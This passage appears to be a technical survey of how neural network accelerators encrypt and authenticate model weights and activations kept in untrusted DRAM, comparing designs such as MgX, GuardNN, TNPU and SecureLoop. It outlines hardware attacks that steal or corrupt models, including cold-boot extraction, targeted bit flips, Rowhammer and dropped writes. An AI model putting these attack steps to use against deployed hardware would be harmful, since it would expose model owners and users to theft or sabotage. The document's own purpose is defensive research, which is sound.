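# Encrypting and hiding neural network weights in accelerators that do not trust their memory

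## What an accelerator keeps in memory and what an attacker there could do

A neural network accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly the multiplication of large matrices. Accelerators range from small processors in phones and cameras to the graphics processing units (GPUs) in datacenters. In almost all of them, the compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, holds only a small part of the model at any moment. The rest is stored on separate dies in DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers. An attacker with access to the hardware, and sometimes one without it, can read or alter the contents of this memory. Memory protection for accelerators aims to keep the model secret and intact, mainly by encrypting data when it leaves the compute die and checking it when it returns.

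Accelerators store weights, the numbers a network learns in training, in memory outside the chip because large models don't fit on it. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated two chips to test *SeDA*, a design for a protected accelerator. One was modelled on Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, with 24 MB of on-chip memory, and the other on a Samsung phone processor, with 480 KB. A language model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes each, almost 600 times the larger chip's memory.

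*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes, layer by layer, the traffic between an accelerator and its DRAM. During inference, when a trained network answers requests, the accelerator fetches a layer's input and weights from DRAM, multiplies them, and writes the results, called activations, back to DRAM for the next layer to use. It reads the weights repeatedly but never writes them, while it constantly overwrites the activations. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip also fetches and stores gradients, the numbers that indicate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights.

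The DRAM comes in several forms. Edge devices typically use low-power DRAM, packaged separately on the circuit board, and an accelerator's host computer often uses plug-in memory modules. Consumer and workstation GPUs use GDDR, a fast graphics DRAM soldered onto the board around the processor. Many datacenter GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM dies in the same package as the compute die. A probe can touch the wires between processor and memory when they run across a board, but with HBM they run inside the package. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, an MIT-led survey, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) note that some GPU security models therefore treat HBM as if it were part of the compute die, an assumption that does not apply to consumer GPUs or to the many accelerators with separately packaged DRAM.

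### Six things an attacker at the memory can do

Most designs draw the trust boundary, the line inside which hardware is assumed to behave and to keep secrets, around the compute die. Everything beyond it belongs to the attacker, who then has these options:

- Read: copy the DRAM or tap the bus, and leave with a working copy of a proprietary model.
- Change: flip a few bits in the weights, so that an object detector stops recognising pedestrians.
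- Replay: put back old data along with its old, still valid check value, so that a driving network sees the road as it was some frames ago.
- Move: swap the contents of two addresses, so that one layer multiplies its input by another layer's weights.
- Drop a write: keep a layer's output from reaching the DRAM, so that the next layer computes on activations left over from an earlier request.
- Watch the order of addresses: log which locations the chip reads and writes, and work out how many layers the network has and how large they are.

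Researchers have carried out several of these attacks on real hardware. DRAM keeps its contents for a short while after it loses power, and for longer when it is cold. Lee and colleagues describe an attack that exploited this to recover a model from a commercial edge accelerator. The attackers chilled the host processor's memory and forced an abnormal boot. They then found the model's bits, which can be stored in a public format, corrected the errors and rebuilt a working network.

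Networks tolerate random noise fairly well, so an attacker who wants to do damage by changing weights has to find the bits that matter. One method in the same survey ranks bits by the gradient of each weight, and 10 to 20 flips then reduce a network to random guessing. Another targets pruned networks, which store the positions of their nonzero weights separately. After 30 flips in this position data, a detector that had correctly found a human and a horse reported a chair. Both methods assume that the attacker already knows the whole model, so keeping the model secret also makes precise tampering harder. During inference the damage lasts, because nothing rewrites the weights.

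Attackers can also tamper with memory through software alone, without physical access to the machine. Rowhammer flips bits in a DRAM row by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. In one case that Lee and colleagues cite, about 20 flips took at most 100 seconds. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that researchers used Rowhammer on GDDR6 memory to degrade the accuracy of AI models, and later to gain control of the host's operating system. Error-correcting memory slowed the attacks but did not stop them.

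*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can drop writes in practice, which had seemed a theoretical concern until recently. The attack uses a small board that sits between a server's memory module and its socket. The board introduces a parity error into a write command and suppresses the alert that should follow. The module discards the write, the processor gets no warning, and the old data still decrypts correctly. The attack targeted Intel and AMD server processors, but an accelerator with soldered or in-package memory has no socket for such a board.

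### Encrypting with a counter

The usual defence comes from secure processors, CPUs designed on the assumption that their memory is hostile. A well-documented example is the engine that Intel built for SGX, its system for running protected programs. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, sets out the design. It uses counter-mode encryption, which in the notation of Hua and colleagues is a single line:

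V = U ⊕ AES_k(address ‖ version number)

Here U is the readable data, V is the encrypted data, and ‖ joins two strings of bits end to end. AES is a standard cipher that turns a 128-bit input into 128 bits that look random to anyone without the key k, which never leaves the compute die. The sign ⊕ is XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. XORing with the same string twice restores the original.

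To write a block, the chip raises the block's version number by one, joins it to the address to form a counter, and encrypts the counter to produce a pad. It XORs the data with the pad and stores the result in DRAM along with the version number. To read the block back, it fetches the version number, regenerates the pad, and XORs the stored data with it. Memory traffic moves in 64-byte blocks, each as long as four AES outputs, so the engine includes a two-bit index in the counter to give each quarter its own pad.

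The data never passes through AES, so the chip can compute the pad while the DRAM is still fetching the block. In *Using Address Independent Seed Encryption and Bonsai Merkle Trees*, Rogers, Chhabra and colleagues cite slowdowns of almost 17% on average, and up to 35%, for older schemes that had to wait for the data to arrive before running it through the cipher.

This fast method is secure only if no counter ever repeats under the same key. If one does, the chip encrypts two plaintexts, P1 and P2, with the same pad. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the pad and leaves C1 ⊕ C2 = P1 ⊕ P2. For example, if P1 = 0110, P2 = 0011 and the pad is 1010, then C1 = 1100 and C2 = 1001. Their XOR is 0101, the same as the XOR of the two plaintexts. An attacker who knows one plaintext can then compute the other. This is a realistic risk for neural networks. If a device first held a public base model and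 then a private fine-tuned version at the same addresses under the same counters, an attacker could use the public weights to recover the private ones.

Xuan and colleagues describe a related mistake. To save chip area, a designer might use one 128-bit pad for all four quarters of a block. An attacker can then find the most common ciphertext value, guess that it encrypts a common plaintext value such as zero, XOR the two to get the pad, and decrypt the rest of the block.

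The counter includes the block's address and a version number, so it differs between blocks and between successive writes to the same block. Version numbers must be long because the chip has to change its key once one runs out. SGX used 56-bit version numbers, and Gueron calculated that exhausting one would take about eight years of continuous writing on a dedicated machine.

### Why a tag is not enough

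Encryption alone does nothing against tampering. Flip a bit of V and the same bit of U flips after decryption, with no warning. So the chip also computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed tag, and stores it with the block:

MAC = H_k(V, address ‖ version number)

H is a keyed hash function, and k is a second secret key, separate from the encryption key. On every read, the chip recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. The comparison fails if someone has changed the block or moved it, because the tag depends on the address. Guessing a valid tag is impractical. SGX's tags were 56 bits long, and a single mismatch locked the memory until a reboot, which generated new keys. Gueron estimated that a successful forgery would take about two million years on average.

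A tag computed over the encrypted block, its address and its version number does not prevent replay. An attacker can record the block, version number and tag that the DRAM holds for one address, wait until the chip writes new data there, and then put the old three back. When the chip reads them, the tag it computes matches the stored one, because it computed that tag earlier from the same block, address and version number. Dropping the write can achieve the same result with less effort, because the old values stay in place. The scheme lacks freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written.

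Replay can also break counter-mode encryption, as *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) explains. If the attacker rolls back a stored version number, the chip's next write raises it to a value it has already used. The pad then repeats, and the attacker can use the XOR trick above. Storing version numbers in DRAM without protecting their freshness therefore also weakens secrecy.

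The risk from replay depends on how the attacker carries it out and which data they target. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for protecting memory modules, considers Rowhammer an impractical route because known attacks flip fewer than ten bits in a line, while a replay has to reproduce an entire old block and its tag. The attacker would instead need to tamper with the memory bus, use a module containing a malicious circuit, or remove a module and plug it back in later. During inference the weights have only one version, so replaying them accomplishes nothing unless the device has loaded an updated model over an old one under the same key. Activations, however, give the attacker a new opportunity for replay at every layer.

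### The integrity tree

If the version numbers were stored on the compute die, the chip could detect replay by checking the old tag against the current number and finding a mismatch. They do not fit there, because at 56 bits for every 64 bytes, a 14 GB model needs about 1.5 GB of them. Secure processors instead use an integrity tree, which needs only a tiny amount of trusted storage at its root.

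Gueron gives an example with four blocks, D0 to D3, whose version numbers are v0 to v3. Each block has a tag that depends on its version number. The four version numbers are stored together in DRAM, and the group has its own tag, which depends on all four numbers and on another counter, r. Only r stays on the compute die.

To read D0, the chip first checks the group's tag against r. A match proves that v0 is current. The chip then checks D0's tag against v0 and releases the data only if both checks pass. To write D2, the chip increments v2 and r and recomputes the tags of D2 and the group. If an attacker later restores all the old state in DRAM (D2, its tag, all four version numbers and the group's tag), the restored values will be consistent with each other. But the group's tag will fail the check because it was computed with the old r, and the die holds the new one.

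During a write, the chip must verify the old group before it updates anything. Otherwise an attacker could put an old v3 next to v2 just before the write, and the chip would compute a new, valid tag that covers the old v3.

With more data the tree grows more levels, each protecting the one below. In SGX every node covers eight others, so each level takes about an eighth of the space of the level below it. By default the engine reserved 128 MB of DRAM, of which 96 MB held protected data, and the root fitted into 4 KB on the die. The tree covers only the version numbers. Rogers and colleagues had shown that this is enough because, when every tag depends on a version number, an attacker who cannot roll back the number cannot pass off old data as current. In their simulations this smaller tree, which they called a Bonsai Merkle Tree, cut the average slowdown caused by integrity checking from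 12.1% to 1.8%.

None of this hides the addresses. Gueron states that preventing traffic analysis was never a goal of the SGX engine. The leak is serious for a neural network because its layers follow one another so regularly. When the chip writes a region of memory and soon reads it back, one layer has ended and the next has begun. A region that the chip only reads probably holds weights. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that recovered a network's architecture from such traffic patterns alone.

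### What the baseline costs, and where designers disagree

For every 64 bytes of data, a 56-bit version number adds 7 bytes (about 11%) and a 64-bit tag adds 8 bytes (12.5%). Together they add more than 23%, not counting the tree. This is consistent with the SGX layout, which has 24 MB of version numbers and tags for 96 MB of data. For the 14 GB model, they would take up roughly 3.3 GB.

The extra bandwidth is a bigger problem than the extra space, since the chip has to fetch all this extra material along with the data. In SGX, a fully verified read accessed six lines of DRAM, compared with one for an unprotected read. A small cache on the die could cut the six to two. Gueron measured an average slowdown of 5.5% on a Go-playing program, but CPU programs get much of their data from the processor's caches and use DRAM comparatively rarely. Hua and colleagues found slowdowns of 20 to 30% when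 they applied general-purpose protection to neural network accelerators, and larger ones when memory bandwidth was scarce.

CPU makers faced the same problem when they extended protection to all of memory, and they gave up freshness. The original SGX protected 96 MB against replay. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out that later Intel and AMD products encrypt all of memory but have replay protection for only a small region or none at all, which they attribute to the overhead of large trees. De Meulemeester and colleagues exploited this lack of replay protection.

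Accelerator designers have taken four approaches instead. Some still encrypt and verify everything, but avoid most of the overhead by deriving version numbers from the network's schedule of computation. Others encrypt only some of the weights, hoping the readable ones are useless without the rest. A third group hides the layout by shuffling weights or disguising the pattern of memory accesses. The fourth approach, used in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, is to trust the memory inside a datacenter GPU's package. Which approach is reasonable depends on how far into a package a physical attacker can reach, and on whether encryption would stop a memory trojan (a malicious circuit in a memory chip or its controller) that targets the weights. It also depends on the overhead of full protection for large language models, which move gigabytes of weights across the memory bus, and on how much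 must still be trusted once everything in memory is encrypted.

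## Encrypting every tensor with counters derived from the computation

Full encryption has a high overhead on a CPU largely because the processor has to store version numbers. A program can write to any address any number of times, so the chip must look up a block's version number before it can decrypt the block. A neural network is far more predictable because a compiler turns it into a list of operations before it runs. The list fixes which tensors the accelerator will write, in what order and how many times. (A tensor is an array of numbers that the chip handles as one object, such as a layer's weights or its activations.) An accelerator that follows such a list can recompute a version number whenever it needs one.

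Deriving version numbers from the computation removes most of the baseline's overhead. The version numbers never leave the compute die, so they need no space in DRAM and no integrity tree, and only the encrypted data and its tags are stored off the die. Full encryption can therefore provide the same protection as the SGX engine, including freshness, without most of the overhead, and designers don't have to decide which weights are worth hiding.

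### Two requirements on a version number

In the first version of MgX, Hua and colleagues set two requirements for version numbers. For security, the chip must use a different number for each write to a given address. If it reuses one, the pad repeats, and an attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts to get the XOR of the plaintexts. For correctness, a read must use the same number as the latest write to that address. Otherwise, decryption produces noise and the tag check fails.

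These rules allow an entire tensor to share one version number, because the counter also contains the address. A layer output that fills 100,000 blocks still gets 100,000 different counters. The chip can write the blocks in any order, provided it writes each address once per version number. Reads never change a version number, so a layer can fetch its input repeatedly and in any order. Version numbers do not have to be secret because, as Hua and colleagues note in the 2022 version of MgX, an attacker gains nothing by knowing them, only by changing them.

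### Two registers and a layer number

MgX keeps two counters in registers on the compute die. CTR_W identifies the current set of weights, and the chip raises it by one when it loads a new model. CTR_I counts inputs, and the chip raises it at the start of each inference. The third ingredient is a layer identifier, vID, which the control unit has anyway because it tracks which layer it is running. The version numbers are:

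weights: CTR_W

activations: CTR_I ‖ vID

In the first formula, loading a fine-tuned model over its public base model raises CTR_W, so the two models get different pads. In the second formula, vID distinguishes the layers within an inference, and CTR_I distinguishes one inference from the next. If a layer writes partial results back to DRAM before it finishes, each write gets its own identifier.

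For a network with three layers, the identifier vID in MgX's pseudocode is 1 for the network's input and 2, 3 and 4 for the outputs of layers 1, 2 and 3. If vID fills the lowest 8 bits of the version number, CTR_I ‖ vID equals 256 × CTR_I + vID. If CTR_W and CTR_I both start at 0, loading the model sets CTR_W to 1, the first input sets CTR_I to 1, and the second input sets CTR_I to 2.

| Input | Step | Reads weights with | Reads activations with | Writes activations with |
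|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store the input | – | – | 1 ‖ 1 = 257 |
| 1 | Layer 1 | 1 | 257 | 1 ‖ 2 = 258 |
| 1 | Layer 2 | 1 | 258 | 1 ‖ 3 = 259 |
| 1 | Layer 3 | 1 | 259 | 1 ‖ 4 = 260 |
| 2 | Store the input | – | – | 2 ‖ 1 = 513 |
| 2 | Layer 1 | 1 | 513 | 2 ‖ 2 = 514 |
| 2 | Layer 2 | 1 | 514 | 2 ‖ 3 = 515 |
| 2 | Layer 3 | 1 | 515 | 2 ‖ 4 = 516 |

Accelerators reuse memory, so suppose the chip has only two buffers for activations. Buffer A holds the input and later the output of layer 2, while buffer B holds the outputs of layers 1 and 3. The writes to A then use the numbers 257, 259, 513 and 515, and the writes to B use 258, 260, 514 and 516, so no number repeats within either buffer.

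Suppose an attacker copies buffer B, including its tags, while it holds layer 1's output for the first input, then restores the copy at the same stage of the second. The chip is about to run layer 2, so it computes the tag with 514. The attacker's tag depends on 258, so the check fails. If the attacker instead drops the write, buffer B still holds the final output of the first inference, whose tags depend on 260, and the check fails again. The chip detects both attacks by reading a single tag, without traversing an integrity tree.

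The scheme needs no extra mechanism for networks with connections that skip layers. In a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, some layers read an output from several layers back. The reading layer uses the same number that the earlier layer used to write the output, and the schedule determines which layer that was. Hua and colleagues handle recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, by unrolling the loop into a chain of ordinary layers.

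The version number is 64 bits long. The layer identifier takes 8 bits, enough for networks of fewer than 256 layers, which leaves 56 bits for CTR_I. The chip can therefore process 2^56 inputs, about 72 quadrillion, before it has to change its key. At 1,000 inputs a second, that would take 2.3 million years. A deeper network needs more bits for its layers, and each extra bit halves the number of inputs. For a network of 1,000 layers at the same speed, Hua and colleagues give 280,000 years. The scheme also needs little storage on the die. Even a variant that keeps a separate number for every layer needs only 1 KB for a 127-layer network.

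### Training and pruning

During training the weights also change, but on a schedule. Hua and colleagues use CTR_I to count training iterations, and they increase CTR_W with each weight update. The forward pass works as in inference, except that the chip keeps all activations for the backward pass. The backward pass only reads them, so their version numbers stay the same. Each gradient tensor corresponds to one activation tensor and can use the same version number, because the two are stored at different addresses.

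The weights need slightly more care because, halfway through a backward pass, the later layers already have their new weights while the earlier ones still have their old ones. The chip has to read each layer's weights under the current number and write them back under the next. In the example above, the first iteration would read all the weights under 1 and write them back under 2.

Frequent updates can also make counters collide. After a few hundred iterations, CTR_W would reach 257, the number under which the table stores the first input. This is harmless as long as weights and activations stay in separate regions of memory, but a pad could repeat if a region's use changed. The 2022 version of MgX prevents this with a two-bit code in the counter that marks the data as weights, activations or gradients.

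Pruning looks like a harder case. Static pruning, which removes weights before deployment, yields a smaller network with its own schedule. Dynamic pruning skips work depending on the input. For instance, the chip may skip a channel (one slice of a layer's output) if more than 90% of its values are zero. With dynamic pruning, the schedule no longer determines exactly which addresses the chip will access. Hua and colleagues counted between 1.94 and 2.24 million memory accesses per image for ResNet-50 under one form of dynamic pruning.

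Skipping accesses does no harm, because neither requirement depends on an unbroken sequence of version numbers. A skipped write leaves a number unused but does not cause any number to be repeated. If layer 1 skips a channel, the old contents stay at those addresses under an old number, but layer 2 never reads them. Layer 2 reads only the channels that layer 1 did write, using the usual number for that layer's output. The method would fail only if a layer read a location that an earlier layer had skipped. Dynamic pruning can omit scheduled accesses, but it never adds new ones. Hua and colleagues checked this by emulating the encryption in software for several pruning methods.

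### How much time MgX saves

For the first version, Hua and colleagues used CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx. They simulated its circuit, configured with 1,024 arithmetic blocks and 8-bit numbers, and passed its memory traffic to a DRAM simulator. The workloads were four image classifiers: LeNet, AlexNet, GoogleNet and ResNet-50. For comparison they modelled an SGX-style engine with an eight-way tree and a 4 KB cache for version numbers and tags.

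The SGX-style engine increased memory traffic by 29.0% in inference and 33.9% in training. MgX increased it by 0.8% and 0.2%, and its slowdown stayed below 1% on every network. The slowdown of 20 to 30% mentioned earlier comes from the paper's introduction, while the averages in its results are 15% for inference and 24% for training. Changing the conventional engine's cache size altered the result by less than 1.2%, because an accelerator streams through its data and rarely returns to a version number while it is still in the cache. The training figures are rough because CHaiDNN supports only inference, so the researchers approximated the backward pass with forward operations and left out the weight update.

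The 2022 version, published at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture, reports higher overheads. Hua and colleagues switched to SCALE-Sim, a simulator from ARM's research division, and modelled two accelerators, one based on Google's first Tensor Processing Unit and a smaller one based on a Samsung phone processor. They dropped LeNet and added the image classifier VGG, the language model BERT and DLRM, which recommends products or posts. MgX's overhead was 3.2% in inference and 4.7% in training, an average of about 4%, compared with 28% for the SGX-style engine.

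This probably reflects a harder test rather than a worse design. The researchers had matched the memory's bandwidth to the chip's computing speed, which left the memory little idle time for extra traffic. Each tag also covered 512 bytes instead of 1 KB, and only 64 bytes in DLRM's lookup tables, because DLRM fetches small, scattered entries. The conventional engine also did worst on DLRM, with 55% more traffic.

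The same study measured the two savings in MgX separately. With computed version numbers but a conventional tag for every 64 bytes, the slowdown was 8% in inference and 12% in training. With larger tagged blocks but stored version numbers, it was 16% and 20%. Computing the version numbers therefore reduces the slowdown more, but the figures below 5% also depend on how much data each tag covers.

The method works wherever writes are regular. Hua and colleagues applied it to accelerators for graph algorithms, where the average overhead fell from 32.7% to 5.0%. They also applied it to a video decoder, which can use the frame number as its version number. *SoftVN* (2022) extends the idea to CPUs, where software supplies version numbers for large data structures with simple access patterns.

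### GuardNN and the untrusted host

A computed version number is only as reliable as whatever computes it. In the 2022 version of MgX, a program on a control processor inside the accelerator computes the version numbers, and the host CPU runs its part in a protected enclave, so the user has to trust both the accelerator and the host. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, aimed to remove the need to trust the host.

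The software that schedules a neural network is large and complicated, and few accelerators could run it themselves. The commands that it sends are simple, however. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit had about a dozen instructions, five of them important. GuardNN leaves the software on an untrusted host and restricts the commands, so that no sequence of them can release a secret. Besides the ordinary instructions that run a layer, the host can issue these:

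- GetPK returns the accelerator's public key and its certificate. The matching private key is embedded in the chip by the manufacturer, which the user has to trust.
- InitSession agrees on a session key with the remote user, clears all old data, creates a new memory key and resets the counters to zero. The reset is safe because the key is new.
- SetWeight and SetInput decrypt what the user has sent, encrypt it again for DRAM and raise the matching counter.
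- SetReadCTR gives the accelerator the version number for reading a range of addresses.
- ExportOutput encrypts the result with the session key, so that only the user can read it.
- SignOutput signs hashes of the input, weights, output and executed instructions.

SetReadCTR lets the untrusted host supply part of a decryption counter. This is safe because the accelerator uses the host's number only for reads. When it writes activations, it takes the version number from its own registers, one of which counts inputs while the other counts the layers that have written output for the current input, so the host cannot make it reuse a pad. If the host supplies a wrong number for a read, the accelerator produces the wrong pad and the data decrypts to noise, but the noise stays on the die, and anything computed from it is encrypted before it leaves. The accelerator therefore does not have to track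 where each tensor came from, and the host's compiler can rearrange the work.

A hostile host can still refuse to run the model, skip layers, run them in the wrong order or supply wrong version numbers. It also learns the network's structure, which it needs for scheduling. But it cannot obtain the weights or the user's data in readable form. It cannot infer them from timing either, because each instruction takes the same time whatever the secret values are. This holds only for accelerators without dynamic pruning, because dynamic pruning makes running time and memory accesses depend on the data.

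GuardNN can therefore protect secrecy without checking integrity. A CPU enclave cannot, because its program is allowed to output secrets, and an attacker who altered the program could make it do so. In this lower-overhead mode, GuardNN does not warn the user if the host or someone tampering with the memory corrupts the answer. That may be acceptable to a company that mainly fears theft of its weights, but it would not be acceptable in a car.

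In GuardNN, the host supplies the version numbers for reads, so it can help an attacker at the memory replay old data even when integrity checking is on. The attacker puts back an old block with its old tag, the host supplies the old version number, and the tag matches. In MgX, the chip would catch this replay at once because it computes the number itself. GuardNN's signed record contains a hash of every instruction and its arguments, including the false number. The user can discover the replay only after the answer arrives, by checking the signature and comparing the hash with the one that the correct sequence should produce.

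Hua and colleagues built the secrecy-only mode on a Xilinx FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and compared it with unmodified CHaiDNN. They ran AlexNet, GoogleNet, ResNet and VGG at several sizes of the accelerator. Throughput dropped by 0.2 to 3.1%, mostly because the three encryption engines were slightly slower than the memory. Adding a fourth engine reduced the largest drop to 1.9%. Setting up a session took 23.1 ms, and importing the weights took between 2.2 and 43.3 ms.

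Signing an answer took 4.8 ms, which the paper treats as negligible. That is fair for VGG, which took about 63 ms per image on the largest 8-bit configuration. But AlexNet took only 4 ms, so a user who wanted every answer signed would wait longer for the signature than for the computation.

Hua and colleagues evaluated the mode with integrity checking using SCALE-Sim and a model of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit. They tested nine networks, including BERT, the image model ViT and the speech model wav2vec2. An SGX-style engine slowed inference by 25% and training by 29%. The text gives GuardNN's average overheads as 1.05% for inference and 1.07% for training, but it also reports a 5% overhead for VGG, which the comparison table lists as a factor of 1.05. The averages are probably factors too, which would make the overheads 5% and 7%, still far below those of the SGX-style engine and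 close to the later results for MgX.

The hardware overhead is small at this scale. Hua and colleagues estimated that matching that Google chip's memory bandwidth of 34 GB per second would take 344 small AES engines, which would add 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power. The FPGA prototype comprises 21,800 lines of code, including 9,000 from the original accelerator, while the trusted code for a CPU enclave typically runs to millions of lines.

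### TNPU's version table

A third design, *TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022), keeps the version numbers in memory but needs very few of them. It is for accelerators that share a chip with a CPU, as in processors for phones and cars. In their slides, Lee and colleagues assume both a malicious operating system and a physical attacker.

As Shrivastava and Sarangi explain in *Seculator* (2022), TNPU stores one version number per tensor in a table in the host CPU's protected memory. A conventional integrity tree covers the table, and an on-chip cache holds the numbers in use. "Tree-less" in the TNPU paper's title therefore refers only to the tensors. At 8 bytes each, the version numbers for a thousand tensors take 8 KB, compared with the 1.5 GB that a conventional engine needs for a 14 GB model. A tree over so little data is shallow and adds little overhead.

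Unlike MgX, the table does not require a formula for each tensor's number, because software can record the number directly, even when the schedule is irregular. However, the user must also trust the CPU's protected memory, the software that maintains the table, and the link between the CPU and the accelerator. GuardNN was designed to avoid this additional trust.

Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated both designs, and their results look much worse than the figures above. They modelled an accelerator with a 32 × 32 grid of multipliers and 240 KB of on-chip memory, running MobileNet, ResNet, AlexNet and two versions of VGG. TNPU was 22% slower than an unprotected chip, an SGX-style engine 32% and GuardNN 44%. In these simulations, GuardNN performed worse than the SGX-style engine it was meant to improve on.

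Most of the disagreement seems to come from the tags. Shrivastava and Sarangi gave GuardNN a tag for every 64-byte block and no cache to hold the tags. They considered larger blocks impractical because each layer would have to read the data in the order the previous layer wrote it. Hua and colleagues assumed 512-byte blocks. The 44% is therefore weak evidence against computed version numbers, but it does show how much the headline figures depend on the tags. Shrivastava and Sarangi also place GuardNN's scheduler in a protected enclave, while GuardNN's own threat model treats the whole host as hostile.

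Seculator returns to computing the version numbers, but in hardware. It describes each layer's loop with a few values, and a small circuit uses them to generate the whole sequence of version numbers. For example, if the chip splits a layer's output into *a* pieces and updates each piece *b* times, it may write version 1 for all *a* pieces, then version 2 for all of them, and so on up to version *b*. The host no longer has to supply version numbers, and the accelerator doesn't need a table of them.

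### What has to hold

All these designs need a single trusted source of version numbers, whether it is a register, a program on the chip or a table in an enclave. In the SGX engine, the hardware raised a block's number on every write, whatever program was running. In MgX, the schedule determines the numbers. If it gives the wrong number for a read, the tag check fails and reveals the error. But if it repeats a number for a write, later reads still decrypt correctly and every tag still matches, so the model works normally while its ciphertext leaks information. A compiler error of this kind could go unnoticed for years, so the user has to trust the compiled schedule as well as the chip.

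A single source of version numbers is also harder to use when other processors share the data. *TensorTEE* (2024) examines systems where a CPU and a separate accelerator work on the same tensors. The CPU's protection keeps a version number for each cache line, while the accelerator keeps one for each tensor, and *TensorTEE* reports significant overhead from the mismatch. Simulations of an accelerator working alone do not include this overhead. They are also weak evidence about GPUs that serve language models, since BERT processes a whole text at once and does not generate it token by token.

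GuardNN and the first version of MgX both treat the model's architecture as public. They leave memory addresses visible, so traffic analysis can still reveal the layers. This exposes little when the design is published and only the weights are secret, but encrypting every tensor this way is not enough to protect an architecture that is a trade secret.

None of these designs protects against an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Hua and colleagues argue that weights are far harder to recover this way than a short cryptographic key, because there are so many of them. But they also cite an attack that recovered an entire network, including its weights, from the electromagnetic signals of a microcontroller. A microcontroller is much simpler than a datacenter accelerator but not so different from the small chips in edge devices, where attackers can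 most easily get physical access.

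## Checking integrity by tile, layer and model

An accelerator that computes its own version numbers still needs tags. Each takes up 8 bytes, so the overhead depends on how much data one tag covers. For the 14 GB language model, assuming it has 32 layers, the totals are:

| One tag for every | Added data | Tags for 14 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 12.5% | 1.75 GB |
| 512 bytes | 1.6% | 219 MB |
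| Layer | practically 0% | 256 bytes |

In their simulations for SeDA, Xuan and colleagues also ran MgX with one tag for every 64 bytes. Traffic rose by 12.51% on the server chip and 12.63% on the phone chip, almost exactly what the tags alone would add, and both chips ran about 11% slower than without protection. Using one tag for every 512 bytes cut the slowdown to 4.28% on the server chip and 2.90% on the phone chip. The paper's wording is unclear about how much traffic rose in this case, but on the server chip it was either 3.6% or 8.9%. Both figures are well above the 1.6% that the tags alone would add, probably because larger blocks make the chip fetch data it does not need.

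### Fetching a whole block to check part of it

A tag depends on every byte of its block, so the chip has to fetch the whole block to check any part of it. Accelerators move data in tiles, which are rectangular pieces of a tensor that fit into on-chip memory. *SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023) explains that giving each tile one tag, the obvious choice, can make the chip fetch extra data, because the layer that writes the tiles and the next layer, which reads them, often divide the same data differently.

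For example, layer 1 might output a grid of 6 × 6 cells, each holding 64 bytes, and write it as three vertical strips, each two columns wide and six rows high. Layer 2 then reads the grid as four squares of 3 × 3 cells. The top left square lies partly in the first strip and partly in the second. If each strip has one tag, the chip must fetch both strips, or 24 cells, to check the 9 cells it needs. The other three squares also straddle two strips each, so layer 2 fetches 96 cells instead of 36 unless the chip has room to keep strips from one square to the next.

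| One tag for each | Cells fetched by layer 2 | Tags fetched | Total bytes | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip (12 cells) | 96 | 8 | 6,208 | 169% |
| Block of 1 × 3 cells | 36 | 12 | 2,400 | 4.2% |
| Single cell | 36 | 36 | 2,592 | 12.5% |

The best block here is one column wide and three rows high. Four of these blocks make a strip and three make a square, so neither layer ever needs only part of a block. Smaller blocks would only add tags, and larger ones would include data that a layer doesn't need.

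Another remedy is to give each layer its own tags. Between the layers, the chip reads the output back, checks it and computes new tags for the blocks that layer 2 uses. Lee and colleagues call this rehashing and try to avoid it. In the example, rehashing would take 36 reads and 36 writes, a total of 72 accesses, which is more than the 60 unnecessary reads it would save.

Tiles can also cause trouble when both layers use the same tile shape, because convolutions read overlapping windows. With a window three columns wide, the chip needs six columns of input to compute four columns of output. The first tile covers columns 1 to 6 and the second covers columns 5 to 10. If one tag covers columns 1 to 6, the chip has to fetch that whole block again to check columns 5 and 6 for the second tile, so it fetches ten columns to use six. Blocks two columns wide would avoid this. Some accelerators first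 convert the convolution into a matrix multiplication, which removes the overlap by storing the shared columns twice but makes the matrix larger.

### Choosing the block size

SecureLoop, by Lee and colleagues, is a planning tool for accelerators. It adds three steps to Timeloop, a program that searches for the tile sizes and order of operations that suit a given chip and network. It first counts the time and energy of encryption for every memory access, then calculates the best block size for each layer. Because a block size that suits one layer's output may suit the next layer's input badly, the last step adjusts the layers together. It uses simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid settling too early.

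A year after SeDA, Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, replaced the search with a formula. For each dimension of the data, it takes the lengths *a* and *b* of the two tiles and the length *o* of their overlap, and computes a greatest common divisor:

block length = gcd(a − o, b − o, o)

In the grid example, the strip is 2 columns wide, the square is 3, and they share 2, so the block's width is gcd(0, 1, 2) = 1. The strip is 6 rows high, the square is 3, and they share 3, so the block's height is gcd(3, 0, 3) = 3. This gives the correct 1 × 3 block. For the overlapping windows, the formula gives gcd(4, 4, 2) = 2, which is also correct.

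With this formula, the chip never has to fetch unneeded data to check a block, but the blocks can be very small. If one layer uses tiles 15 columns wide and the next uses tiles 16 columns wide, the block shrinks to a single column. SecureLoop's search could accept fetching a little unneeded data in exchange for fewer tags. The number of blocks matters less in the 2026 design, which combines their tags instead of storing each one, so more blocks require more hashing on the die but add no traffic.

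### One tag for a whole layer

The idea of combining tags comes from Seculator, the design with the version-number circuit described in the previous section. The final version of Seculator, *Securator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023), keeps no block tags in DRAM.

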